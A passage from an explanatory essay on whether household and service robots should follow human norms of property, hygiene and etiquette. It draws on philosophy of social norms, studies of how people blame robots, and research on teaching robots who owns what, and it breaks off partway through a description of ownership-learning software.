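# Should service robots follow human norms of property, hygiene and etiquette?

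## What does it mean for a robot to follow a social norm?

A service robot does useful non-industrial tasks for people, such as cleaning, cooking, fetching or serving. It works among people who expect one another to leave other people's belongings alone, keep food clean and be polite. Most of these expectations are unwritten. Companies are now taking orders for household robots with arms and hands, so whether a robot should meet them, and how it could, have become practical questions.

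The word "robot" needs care because many of these machines rely on a human operator. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, follows ISO 8373:2021 in *World Robotics* (2025), which requires a robot to have "a degree of autonomy". Under that standard, an arm that someone steers remotely is only a "robotic device". The federation also distinguishes consumer robots, which a layperson can set up and run, from professional robots, which need a trained operator. Neither kind has to be a social robot, which *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm et al., 2023) defines as a robot designed to interact with people in interpersonal ways. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is not designed for such interaction, but it works around people's feet and belongings.

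### The robots now at work

Most service robots are simple. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots and almost 250,000 professional ones in 2025. The count covers only 238 suppliers, so the true totals are presumably higher. Of the consumer robots sold in 2024, 97% did domestic tasks such as vacuuming, window cleaning and lawn mowing. Suppliers sold only 536 robots for care at home that year, according to the federation's *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025).

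Hospitality robots, which work in hotels, restaurants and similar places, were the second-largest group of professional robots in 2025, after transport and logistics. Most of them guide visitors, give information or provide a video link for someone elsewhere, so they have little reason to touch food or anyone's property. Some robots do serve meals. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) include a photograph of a robot arm serving rice dishes in a staff canteen.

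The question is more pressing for humanoids, because they can pick things up. Suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025 for commercial and professional work, and the International Federation of Robotics says that most current uses are specialised and often need a human teleoperator. The closest thing to a home product is NEO, a 168-centimetre, 30-kilogram humanoid from 1X. The company's launch post, *NEO Home Robot*, lists a price of $20,000, or $499 a month, and planned first deliveries in 2026, mainly in the United States. Early owners get "basic autonomy", according to the product page, *NEO*. For chores the robot has not learned, a 1X employee, called the "Expert", takes over at a scheduled time.

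*Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes how a 1X employee can operate the company's NEO robot remotely. The owner books the session and grants access by voice or phone. The employee sees the home through two cameras in the robot's head and moves its body using a virtual-reality headset, while rings of light at the robot's ears change colour. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, but SMARTmania points out that this won't hide letters on the table. In an early press trial, with a person steering every movement, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. Since the employee keeps or breaks the household's norms during such a session, the question of whether the robot itself follows them arises only when software controls the robot.

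Software is getting better at housework. In September 2026, the company Figure published results from 30 homes that its control model, Helix 2.5, had not met in training. A humanoid robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, completing the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Tidying a living room meant collecting scattered objects and putting them in a basket, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. The completion rate does not show what the robot would do with an object that its owner wanted left where it was.

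### Clearing up after dinner

1X gives getting ready for a dinner with guests as an example of a job for an expert. Suppose that the dinner is over, no expert is connected, and the host has told the robot to clear up. A guest has left her phone beside her plate, next to her half-full glass. A knife that has cut raw chicken is in the kitchen. The host is in the middle of a long story.

The instruction covers none of this, so the robot's planner, the software that chooses its sequence of actions, has to fill in the rest. The planner is now often a vision-language model, which takes in images and text together. A well-brought-up ten-year-old would leave the phone alone, ask about the glass, wash the knife before it touched anything else, and hold off stacking plates in front of the host. She would probably do most of this without thinking, and might struggle to state the rules she was following.

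### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) gives an influential definition in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*. A rule is a social norm in a population, for a given type of situation, if enough members know that the rule exists and applies there, and prefer to conform to it if they believe that enough other people conform (an empirical expectation) and that enough other people expect them to conform (a normative expectation). For some people, the normative expectation counts only if those others might also punish or reward them. People differ in how many others they consider enough, and a person conforms when she thinks her threshold has been reached.

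Bicchieri's definition is meant for situations in which people's interests partly conflict, and a simple game shows why the preference has to be conditional. Two flatmates each decide whether to scrub the pans they use. If both scrub, each gets a payoff of 3; if neither does, each gets 1; if only one does, the scrubber gets 0 and the other gets 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a flatmate who cares only about her own payoff won't scrub, whatever the other does. A norm follower likes it best when both scrub, then when neither does, then when only the other does, and least when only she does. So she scrubs only if she expects the other to. With two norm followers, the dilemma becomes a coordination game that can settle on both scrubbing or neither scrubbing.

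A robot doesn't lose free time by scrubbing pans, and we need not assume that it has preferences of this sort. The definition describes the people in the room, and the robot has to get their expectations right.

*Explaining Norms* (2013), by Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood, defines norms without requiring that people act on them. On this definition, quoted in Gaus's (2014) review of the book, a principle is a norm in a group if and only if a significant proportion of the members hold the matching normative attitudes and a significant proportion know that they do. A normative attitude may be a belief that one ought to act in a certain way, or a readiness to resent people who do not. In the book's test case, the members of a group all condemn urinating in public pools and all know that the others condemn it, but they all do it anyway, mistakenly believing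 that the others refrain. Brennan and colleagues hold that the norm still exists. Gaus would rather judge a theory of norms by what it explains than by how well it fits the English word, and he thinks Bicchieri's theory does well by that measure.

The difference could affect how a robot behaves in a kitchen. Suppose everyone in a family agrees that people should rinse their own plates, but they all know that nobody does. For Brennan and colleagues, the norm is in force. For Bicchieri, a rule can exist as a norm but go unfollowed because people don't expect others to comply. A robot that learned by watching this family would leave the plates alone, while one that learned by asking would rinse them. In most cases the two accounts agree, and a shorter definition is enough. A social norm is a rule people prefer to follow because they believe that others in their group follow it and think it should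 be followed. Neither account implies that the norm is a good one.

Several other things look like social norms from across the table:

- A law has formal sanctions behind it. A guest who goes home with the host's silver spoons may end up in court.
- A moral rule binds regardless of what other people do. A cook who knows that the chicken has gone off must not serve it, even in a house where everyone else would.
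- A personal preference is one person's liking. The host wants the glasses upside down on the shelf.
- A habit needs no expectations about anyone. Bicchieri gives the example of brushing her teeth, which she would do whether or not others did.
- A convention solves a problem of coordination, and following it costs nobody anything much. Forks go on the left.
- A house rule is one that the members of a household set for themselves and may state to the robot, such as no shoes indoors.

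Watching people is a poor way to tell whether they are following a norm, especially when the norm is a prohibition. At most dinners, nobody picks up another person's phone. A robot that had watched a thousand such dinners could not tell from that whether people forbid touching someone else's phone or merely have no interest in doing so. Bicchieri argues more generally that an observer cannot say whether a proscription explains the absence of a behaviour without finding out what people believe and expect.

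Philosophers also disagree about how to separate moral norms from social norms. Brennan and colleagues treat them as distinct because people justify a moral norm without appeal to what anyone does. Gaus objects that respect for property seems to be both. On many views it is part of justice, but it binds a person only as long as other people mostly respect property too.

### Property, hygiene and etiquette

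Most mistakes in clearing a table break one of three kinds of norms. Ownership norms permit or forbid an action on an object because of who owns it, and they protect the guest's phone. Hygiene norms, which apply to the knife, concern what must be clean, what may touch what, and when to wash something or throw it away. Etiquette covers manners, such as when to interrupt, whom to serve first and when to knock, and it gives the robot a reason to wait for the end of the story.

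Calling etiquette a family of social norms goes against Bicchieri, who classes it with traffic rules as convention. She seems right about rules about forks. But a hungry guest who waits until everyone has a plate and a bored guest who lets the host finish both give something up, which makes these rules look more like the case of the flatmates' pans. Brennan and colleagues take their model social norm from table manners, citing Oxford dons who pass the port to the left because it is "the done thing". They also think that norms in general serve to make people accountable to one another. People do hold one another to account for manners, even when following them takes no sacrifice, and that is reason enough to count etiquette among the social norms.

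A single act, such as reaching for a guest's half-full wine glass, can fall under norms of property, hygiene and etiquette at once. The glass belongs to the host, but the guest has a claim on it and the wine until she has finished. Because she has drunk from it, it cannot go back among the clean glasses or to another guest. Reaching across her face while she listens to the host would be rude. If the robot waits for a pause and carries the glass straight to the dishwasher without letting it touch anything, it follows the norms of etiquette and hygiene but still violates her claim by taking away a drink she wanted.

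### Three ways to follow a norm

A robot can leave the phone on the table for different reasons. It may do so only because somebody built it to behave as the norm requires. Nyholm and colleagues describe how a Roomba vacuum cleaner detects obstacles and steers around them. If the obstacle is a phone that has slipped to the floor, the guest's property is safe, although nothing in the robot's design concerns property. NEO's forbidden rooms work similarly. An owner can mark the bathroom as off limits, which stops the robot from intruding there but, as SMARTmania notes, also stops it from cleaning there.

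The robot may instead represent the norm and reason from it. Its software then holds, in some form, that the phone is the guest's, that others may not move her things without her consent, and that she can give that consent. We can tell this robot from the first by changing the facts. Bicchieri uses a test of this kind on people, asking whether a truthful man would go on telling the truth once he learned that everyone around him lies. If the guest at the dinner asks the robot to pass her the phone, a robot with a fixed ban on touching phones will leave it where it is, while one that reasons from ownership will hand it over.

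In the most demanding sense, following a norm means understanding why people hold it. People mind others handling their phones partly because of what is on them. A robot that understood this would see a problem with turning a phone face up to wipe underneath, even if it knew no rule against doing so.

Brennan and colleagues reserve the word "follow" for someone who acts as a norm requires because the norm requires it, so in their terms the vacuum cleaner conforms to the norm without following it. They leave open how much thought following a norm takes. According to Bicchieri, people mostly comply automatically, applying stored default rules triggered by situational cues, and notice the beliefs behind those rules only when something contradicts those beliefs. So responding at once, without visible deliberation, does not make a robot less of a norm follower than the ten-year-old. A robot falls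 short of following a norm if its behavior stays the same when people's expectations change.

The debate about service robots is mainly about the middle possibility, that a robot represents norms and reasons from them. Built-in conformity is enough for a machine with one job, but designers can't foresee every object a service robot will encounter. Full understanding raises questions about machine minds, but we can decide whether a robot should leave a phone alone without answering them. Those questions become relevant again in situations the known rules don't cover. Vision-language models make it somewhat harder to tell which possibility applies. A planner built on one may output the right rule when asked, but only tests can establish whether that rule also determines how the robot acts.

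### From dilemmas to dinner

These questions belong to machine ethics, the study of how to make machines act in morally acceptable ways, as distinct from how people should use them. For a long time the field's best-known cases were emergencies, such as a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, or a self-driving car that cannot avoid hitting somebody. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen discuss trolleys in *Moral Machines* (2008), an early and much-cited book in the field, but they also argue that robots with social tasks need some ability to pick up the norms of the place where they work. They distinguish operational morality, where designers and users settle everything in advance, from functional morality, where the machine itself can assess some of what is at stake. This distinction is similar to the one between built-in conformity and reasoning from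 a norm.

Arnold and Scheutz (2017), in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, turned to more everyday situations. They complained that research on human-robot interaction had mostly paired one person with one robot for one short task. They wanted more attention to the effects of a robot's body and touch, to the competing interests in even a single exchange, and to groups. In one of their invented scenarios, a child and a robot are playing a clapping game in the family living room when the child slips up and shoves the robot, and a parent angrily yanks the child away. The robot registers the child's distress, puts a game on its chest screen and beckons the child into its warm lap. The gesture is kind and nobody is in danger, but the robot has intervened while a parent is telling off a child.

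In another scenario, a resident of a centre for older people eats sugary food that family and doctors have asked staff to withhold, and then wants the robot to keep a secret about health and treatment. Arnold and Scheutz doubt that such a case has a solution and would call it a negotiation, in which perhaps no one's interest prevails entirely. Their paper contains no experiment, so it cannot show how common these situations are. Its argument hardly depends on that, because a household robot will do chores such as clearing the table every evening and may never face a trolley problem. They asked for studies that run longer than a laboratory visit and record how people go on to treat one another as well as what they think of the robot.

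## Why should a machine follow rules made for people?

Studies of everyday conduct can show what people expect of a robot, but not whether anyone ought to make robots meet those expectations. People keep most norms partly because they benefit when others keep them too. That reason doesn't apply to a robot, which owns no phone, can't fall ill from raw chicken and loses nothing when someone interrupts it. Any reason for it to follow these norms has to come from the people around it, or from whoever built it, sold it or switched it on.

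### The guest's claim

The simplest argument starts from the phone beside the plate.

1. The guest has a claim that nobody moves her phone without her consent.
2. People who set a machine to work among other people's things must answer for what it does to those things.
3. So whoever deploys the robot must make sure that it respects her claim.

This argument doesn't depend on what the robot understands. A claim of this kind is a claim against people, so if a draught blew the phone off the table, nobody would have wronged its owner. The second premise distinguishes a robot from a draught, because somebody bought the robot, switched it on and told it to clear up, much as somebody lets a dog off its lead.

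Ordinary judgements seem to fit that premise. In the experiments in *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025), participants never blamed property capable of acting more than they blamed its owner. The article also notes that people often blame self-driving cars more than they blame human drivers for similar accidents, but this doesn't show how much they would blame the cars' owners.

"Whoever deploys the robot" can cover several parties. The host gave the instruction, the company trained the planner and, in a remote session, a 1X employee uses the robot to pick up the phone. Dividing responsibility between them may be hard, but that doesn't weaken the guest's claim, because she agreed to none of these arrangements.

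The conclusion is about an outcome, which could be achieved by building conformity into the robot or by a host asking everyone to put their phones away before dinner. The argument also covers only norms that protect something people have a claim to. For example, a guest plainly has a claim not to be served salad cut with the knife used for chicken, but she has no claim to have her fork placed on the left.

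### Planning around other people

People rely on norms when they plan. A guest leaves her phone on the table when she goes to the bathroom because she expects it to be there when she returns. A host leaves a knife by the sink, assuming that whoever picks it up next will wash it. If a robot ignores these norms, its owner burdens other people with guarding their things, giving warnings and checking up on the robot. If nobody should impose such a burden without a good reason, then the robot should follow the norms that people plan around.

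This argument covers more than the guest's claim, since people also plan around mere conventions, such as which drawer the knives are kept in. But people can plan around any regular behavior, even if it breaks human norms. Suppose a robot carried every phone it found to a bowl by the front door. The host would know within a week where to look, but the guest, on her first visit, would think that someone had stolen her phone. So the argument is strong for visitors and strangers, and weaker for people who live with the robot and can learn its habits, as owners of robot vacuums already do when they pick cables up off the floor before starting them.

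It also assumes that people expect robots to follow human norms. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, think this plausible where a machine fills a familiar role. People might find it natural to give orders to an assistant, human or artificial, and odd to give them to a supervisor of either kind. But the paper also gives reasons why human norms might not carry over, and according to *Social appropriateness in HMI*, it is unclear whether findings about appropriate behaviour between people apply to machines. People can also adjust their expectations to a robot's bad behaviour. If guests learn that robots sweep up everything on a table, they'll keep their phones in their pockets, and the robot will cause less trouble even though its behaviour hasn't improved.

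### Who is the polite one?

Two philosophers give manners a more serious job. In *Appearing Respectful* (1999), Sarah Buss argues that by treating one another politely, people directly acknowledge that the other person deserves respect. Cheshire Calhoun, in *The Virtue of Civility* (2000), treats civility as a way of communicating respect, tolerance and consideration, which works only through conventions that the other person can read. On either account, rudeness can wrong someone even if it costs her nothing else. Applied to the robot, the argument would go like this:

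1. Courteous acts communicate to other people that they matter.
2. People who share a table owe one another that communication.
3. A robot that takes away a plate in front of someone in mid-sentence fails to provide it, or communicates the opposite.
4. So the robot should keep the manners of the table.

It is hard to say who is communicating when a robot is polite. It might be the robot. Calhoun's emphasis on display supports this, because a bored waiter can be civil without feeling anything for the diners. But the waiter could have been rude and chose not to be. Earp and colleagues point out that human attention is limited, so a person's choice of where to direct it can mean a great deal. They assume that AI systems will be neither conscious nor sentient for the foreseeable future, and note that such systems can keep up many interactions at once without tiring. A robot gives up nothing by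 waiting for someone to finish a story, so its waiting may honour the speaker no more than an automatic door that opens for everyone.

Perhaps a robot's courtesy is its maker's. A company that programs its robot to wait has decided how to treat people, but it made that decision once, for every customer, without knowing who they would be. Earp and colleagues describe the provider as a third party in most relationships between a person and an AI system. The provider can decide whether the system is friendly, professional or flirtatious, and can change that later. After an update, for example, the AI companion Replika stopped returning users' sexual advances. Providers also want people to keep using their products, so a warm manner may reflect that interest more than regard for the user.

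The owner is a better candidate for the person whose respect a robot's manners express. A host who lets a robot reach across a guest's face treats her much as he would if he left the television on all through dinner. A host who has set the robot to wait has taken some trouble for her. He knows who she is, and she can complain to him. But this explanation doesn't fit our dinner example well, because the host is the one telling the story. He can hardly show himself respect through his own robot. He wants it to wait so that he can finish the story.

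A robot can convey a person's courtesy without being courteous itself, as a bunch of flowers can. This is a stronger reason for robots to follow some manners than others. If a robot barges in on a guest, she can reasonably take it as a sign of neglect, because someone should have prevented it. She has less reason to take "please" as a sign of respect when the manufacturer programmed it into every robot it sold.

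### Does it matter where the fork goes?

In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), the philosopher Philippa Foot examined the word "should" in rules of etiquette. A hypothetical imperative depends on something a person wants, so someone who no longer wants to catch a train has no need to hurry. But a rule of etiquette, such as answering a third-person invitation in the third person, still applies to someone who thinks it is nonsense or doesn't care. He can still sensibly ask why he should follow it. So a rule can apply to a person without, by itself, giving him a reason to act on it.

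A robot is an extreme case of Foot's indifferent guest. The rule "forks go on the left" applies to a table laid by a robot as much as to any other, but that doesn't show that anyone should build the robot to follow it. The reason has to come from somebody's aims, such as the host's wish for the table to look right, so there is no reason if nobody in the house minds.

Foot was mainly concerned with morality, and concluded that moral judgements have no better claim than etiquette to bind people regardless of what they want. Many philosophers reject that conclusion. If she was right, even the argument about the phone applies only to a host who cares about his guest, or at least about what will happen if he treats her badly. Hosts who care about neither are presumably rare, so the dispute matters less for the design of a household robot than it otherwise would.

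The psychologist Elliot Turiel distinguished moral from conventional rules by how people reason about them. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* how researchers now use the distinction. A conventional rule, such as one about dress or queuing, rests on agreement or authority. A moral rule, such as the one against hurting people, rests on what the act does to its victim, so people judge the act wrong even where no rule forbids it.

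This suggests a rough test for a robot, which is whether the host's permission would make an act all right. If he wants the forks on the right, the robot should put them there. If he tells it to put the guest's phone in the dishwasher, or to slice the bread with the knife used on the chicken, his permission doesn't make that all right.

The test doesn't separate etiquette neatly from property and hygiene. Property has its own conventions, such as whether a bottle that a guest brings becomes the host's to open. People can also use a convention to hurt someone, as when a host lays seven places for eight guests. Buss and Calhoun can accept that rules about forks are as arbitrary as words, because people can insult one another with words too.

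A little evidence suggests that young children apply conventions to people and robots alike. Zeng and colleagues told 36 preschoolers in Changsha, China, about humans and robots that kept or broke everyday rules such as queuing. The children then saw pictures of a vehicle heading towards some of these characters, decided whether to divert it, and rated how appropriate their decision was. The ratings were about the same for humans and robots. In a second study, about moral behaviour, children rated saving a badly behaved human as more appropriate than saving a badly behaved robot, but the difference between the two studies was not statistically significant. Because the children rated decisions about rescues, the results are only indirect evidence of what they would think of a robot that jumped a queue.

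### What people learn from pointless rules

The case for following rules about fork placement is less obvious. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "important" if one person's compliance directly gives someone else a material benefit, and "silly" if it doesn't. This differs from Turiel's distinction because a convention can be important in this sense. Driving on the left is a convention, for example, but other drivers benefit a great deal when people stick to it. People may also take a "silly" rule seriously.

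One example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke every part over a fire, including the feathers, use only dark feathers, and make far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A machine that learned arrow-making by working out which steps improve the arrow would drop many of these practices and break Awá norms. The others mock the one man who uses bright feathers and makes his arrows much too long.

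Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that such rules carry information. People who rely on important rules need to know whether bystanders will back them up when someone breaks one, and silly rules give them cheap opportunities to find out. In the model, members of a group all know the rules. Each member either always punishes violations or never does, but nobody knows the share of punishers, θ. Each round goes as follows:

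1. Members decide whether to stay in the group. Leaving pays 0, and a member who leaves has no reason to come back.
2. Those who stay meet in random pairs, under either an important rule or a silly one.
3. Punishers pay a small cost, c, to signal that they would punish a violation.
4. Chance makes one member of the pair the potential victim and the other the bystander.
5. An outsider, called the scofflaw, obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
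6. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the scofflaw obeys and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim gains and loses nothing.

Ignoring the signalling cost, a victim can expect θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1 under an important rule, so membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers. Members estimate θ as α/(α + β), where α and β count the punishers and non-punishers they have met, plus starting values that represent past experience. With starting values of 30 and 20, the estimate is 0.6, and meeting one non-punisher lowers it only to 30/51, or about 0.59. Starting values of 1.2 and 0.8 also give 0.6, but one non-punisher lowers the estimate to 1.2/3, or 0.4, so leaving starts to look attractive.

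Silly rules help because they give members more encounters to learn from. The density, d, is the share of encounters that fall under silly rules. The model adjusts how members discount the future so that these encounters add to the important ones instead of replacing them. At a density of 0.9, a member has about ten encounters for every important one, so she learns about her neighbours much faster than she runs risks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if signalling is free, the benefit of being told θ exactly shrinks to zero as d approaches 1, because members will have learned it for themselves.

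They then ran simulations with groups of 100, using 1,000 groups in the base case. When θ was 0.6 and members were already confident of it, silly rules were only a burden. If each signal reduced a member's payoff by 0.02, the densest groups collapsed quickly while the least dense kept their size. But when members had the weak starting values and signalling reduced payoffs only slightly, about 75% of groups with a density of 0.9 survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. At lower densities, even the groups that survived lost most of their members. In a further test, θ had actually fallen to 0.4, so members were better off leaving, and the dense groups broke up sooner. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to software agents that learn by trial and error, and found the effect stated in its title.

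The model gives only limited support for having a robot put the fork on the left for the sake of social order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether people would know less about one another if large numbers of machines ignored silly rules, and they leave the question open. In the model, members learn from other people's readiness to punish. A robot that lays the fork correctly whoever is watching gives the guests no evidence about whether anyone would object to a fork on the right. It may even remove an occasion on which one person would have made a mistake and another would have shown disapproval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have a similar worry about robots that enforce silly rules, since the rules might become fixed and lose their value as signals.

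The model also leaves out the burden on the person who complies. One of the paper's examples of a silly rule is a dress code that requires a head covering in public, which is a significant burden for someone who doesn't want to wear one.

The distinction is more useful for setting priorities. A robot that treated every enforced rule as equally important would neglect them all equally when it ran short of time. In that situation, it should wash the knife and leave the forks where they are. It should also expect silly rules to differ from house to house for no reason, so it can't work them out from what is good for people and has to learn them in each house. *Reading the Room* (2026) isolates this kind of learning in language models with 48 norms designed to be absent from their training data. One type turns an instruction such as "write in more than 400 words" into an unstated rule, which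 the model must infer from its interactions with a community.

### Norms for robots only

Perhaps it is a mistake to start from human norms. People get hungry and tired and care about their standing, and many of their rules exist to manage this. For example, they are expected to offer the last potato round before taking it, to share the washing up, and in some houses to let the oldest guest eat first. A robot doesn't get hungry or tired and has no status, so on this view it needs norms of its own.

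This position draws largely on Earp and colleagues, although they write mainly about conversational AI. An AI system plausibly has no needs that anyone could meet, and it is unclear whether it could ever have legitimate authority over a person. It works without fatigue, partiality or self-interest. They think people may therefore come to expect different things of machines than of humans in similar roles, and they want designers and regulators to shape those expectations deliberately.

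Rules often exist to protect people other than the one following them. A robot can't get food poisoning, but it should still wash the knife because the guests can. The rules that a robot could ignore are mostly those that divide burdens and honours among the people who follow them. For example, a robot doesn't need to take turns washing up, because it can do it every night. Other rules should probably be stricter for robots. A person who glances at a message on a guest's phone will soon forget it, but a robot's cameras may record it. A code for robots would then be mostly the human one, with some rules removed and a few added, and guests would have to learn each difference.

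### One dilemma, two agents

In two online experiments with 316 people, Malle and colleagues (2015) tested whether people already apply different norms to robots than to humans. In their story, a runaway train in a coal mine is about to kill four miners. A repairman, or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. Participants judged whether switching was permissible and how much blame the agent deserved for its decision. The researchers reported that people expected the robot, more than the man, to sacrifice the one miner, and blamed the robot more than the man for not doing so. They blamed the man more for switching than for doing nothing.

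The finding about norms has not held up well. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, reanalysed data from 127 of the original participants. They found that 73.5% judged switching permissible for the robot and 65.4% for the man, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). They also report that in later American studies by Scheutz and Malle, the norms for the two agents were indistinguishable. In their own second experiment, the agent had to open a chute and drop a worker to his death to stop the train. Americans again made no distinction, with 54.8% permitting it for the robot and 56.8% for the human, but Japanese participants permitted it more often for the robot (50.6%) than for the human (39.7%).

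The difference in blame has replicated better, but it is small. Komatsu and colleagues report an average effect size of 0.25 across studies with more than 3,000 Americans. They also found the difference in their own experiments, although it was not significant on its own among the Americans in the second experiment. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016) added drawings of the agent. They found the difference for a mechanical-looking robot in a first experiment with 633 people, but failed to replicate it with 941. It appeared again with 423, although it was not significant for the illustrated robot (p = 0.08). The table gives average blame, which participants rated on a slider from none to the most possible.

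| Experiment | Human did nothing | Robot did nothing | Human intervened | Robot intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komatsu and colleagues, first (Japan) | 22.0 | 30.4 | 38.3 | 36.3 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, second (Japan and US) | 14.3 | 23.7 | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, first (mechanical robot) | 27.8 | 31.4 | 47.9 | 24.0 |
| Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, third (mechanical robot, illustrated) | 32.2 | 38.7 | 49.9 | 33.6 |

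These results differ slightly. In the experiments by Komatsu and colleagues, people blamed the robot more than the human for standing by and blamed the two about equally for acting. In the other two, most of the difference comes from people blaming the robot less for acting. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues also concluded that people judge a humanoid robot much as they judge a human, which would matter for a machine like NEO. But when they compared the humanoid directly with the mechanical robot in the first experiment, the difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

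Other studies have found different patterns. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023), participants rated an AI's conduct as less moral than a human's whether it acted or not, but their judgements of permissibility and wrongness showed no asymmetry. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that blame depended on whether an agent had violated a norm, not on whether the agent was a human or a machine. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) describes the evidence on blaming artificial agents as mixed and strongly dependent on context, which seems right.

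People seem more willing to apply norms to a robot than to blame it. In the first Japanese experiment, 7.1% of participants rejected the robot as a target of moral judgement when explaining what was permissible, and 15.4% did so when explaining blame. Some said the blame belonged to the robot's programmers. This fits the argument about the guest's phone, in which the norm applies to the robot's actions and a person is responsible for them.

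People may also judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) attributes this conclusion to earlier work with more than 80 randomised experiments. If it holds at home, a robot that snatched a phone away from spilled wine and then dropped it would get less credit for trying than a guest who did the same.

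## How can a robot know what belongs to whom, and what must it then do?

A workable property rule for a robot has to specify which action is allowed, on which object, and with whose permission. Parents often tell children not to touch what isn't theirs, but a robot owns nothing, so that rule would stop it from picking up even a plate. A rule that it may touch only the host's belongings would let it take away a guest's unfinished drink, because the glass is the host's, but would stop it from handing the guest her phone when she asks.

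### Ownership as a bundle of permissions

Lawyers often treat ownership as a bundle of rights that several people can hold between them. For a household robot, the important rights are permissions to use, move, lend and discard a thing. If a neighbour lends the host a casserole dish, the host may cook in it and keep it in his cupboard, but he may not give it away, and the neighbour can ask for it back. A couple who bought a coffee machine together share all the permissions. An owner can also lose a permission for a while. If a teenager's parents have locked up her tablet until morning, she still owns it but may not use it tonight.

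Several critics reject this picture, including the legal scholar Larissa Katz, who insists in *Exclusion and Exclusivity in Property Law* that ownership has a well-defined structure of its own. Young children also seem to have a simpler idea of ownership, mainly that it excludes other people. *Ownership Rights*, by Nancekivell, Millar and colleagues, describes experiments in which preschoolers listed the things a person could do with an object. The children listed many uses when the person owned the object and when nobody did, but few when it belonged to someone else. They often added, without being asked, that people shouldn't use other people's things.

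A robot probably needs both ideas. A list of permissions can record that the robot may wash the neighbour's dish but not throw it away. But when the host says "throw that out", the robot also needs to know who can change those permissions, which in this case is the neighbour.

### How people work out who owns what

A phone's appearance doesn't show who owns it, so people rely on other cues. Much of the research on these cues comes from the psychologist Ori Friedman and his colleagues, who mostly study children. In *Determining who owns what*, Friedman and Neary (2008) found that three- and four-year-olds assume the first person they see with an object owns it, even if someone else has it later. The children had trouble giving up this assumption despite evidence against it, although one of the five experiments showed that they sometimes can.

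Children also use other cues to ownership, according to a review by Nancekivell, Van de Vondervoort and Friedman (2013), *Young Children's Understanding of Ownership*. From late in their fourth year, they judge that an object belongs to whoever decides whether others may use it. They also use stereotypes, such as that computers belong to adults. By the age of two they learn who owns things from what people tell them, and three- and four-year-olds trust such testimony over the fact that someone else is holding the object.

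Most of these cues would lead a robot to the right answer about the phone. The guest took it out of her bag, she decides whether her neighbour at the table may scroll through the photos, and she will say it is hers if asked. But the phone's location would mislead the robot. In six experiments with 504 children, Goulding and Friedman (2018), in *The Development of Territory-Based Inferences of Ownership*, found that children expect people to own what is on their land. Three-year-olds said that a man owned the things on his lawn in 91% of their answers. Four- and five-year-olds extended this to buried treasure that he didn't know about. A robot that reasoned this way would conclude that everything in the flat, including the phone, belongs to the host.

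People correct this inference when they know an object's history. Goulding and Friedman give the example of a shovel in someone's yard, which we stop assuming is the householder's once we hear he borrowed it. They found that between the ages of three and five, children start to consider where an object came from. A robot could make the same correction if it had noticed what the guests brought in, but not if it started looking only when the host told it to clear the table.

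### Learning from "Don't, that's Casey's!"

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, turned some of this into software for Baxter, a robot with two arms. The software stores three kinds of information:

1. Rules that forbid an action under certain conditions, such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", where "any" means any person the system is tracking. Conditions can also refer to things like colour or location. Whatever no rule forbids, the robot may do.
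2. Permissions for particular objects, which can serve as exceptions to a rule. For example, the robot may handle all of Blake's belongings except Blake's favourite pencil.
3. A graph that links every object to every person, with a probability that the person owns it. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because people can own things together.

Suppose the system is tracking only Alexis and estimates a 0.75 probability that she owns a wallet on the table. The rule against throwing away people's property then applies to the wallet with a strength of 0.75. The user sets an obedience threshold in advance. If 0.75 is above that threshold, the robot leaves the wallet alone. Otherwise, it throws the wallet away.

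The user's choice of threshold matters a great deal, and the right value depends on the action. Suppose binning somebody's property is L times as bad as leaving a piece of rubbish on the table. If p is the probability that the object has an owner, binning it makes sense only when p × L is less than 1 − p, so p must be below 1/(L + 1). If L is 99, the robot should leave anything with more than a 1% chance of being someone's. If the robot is only sliding the object aside to wipe underneath, a mistake might be no worse than leaving the table dirty, and the threshold could be 50%.

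The system learns its rules from people's corrections. Tan and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" This tells the robot that the mug is Casey's, that it must not pick up this mug, and that the reason is Casey's ownership. The software handles such remarks as follows:

- If someone forbids an action that no rule yet covers, the software starts with a rule that would forbid the action on everything. It then adds conditions until the rule still covers the new case but as few as possible of the cases people have allowed.
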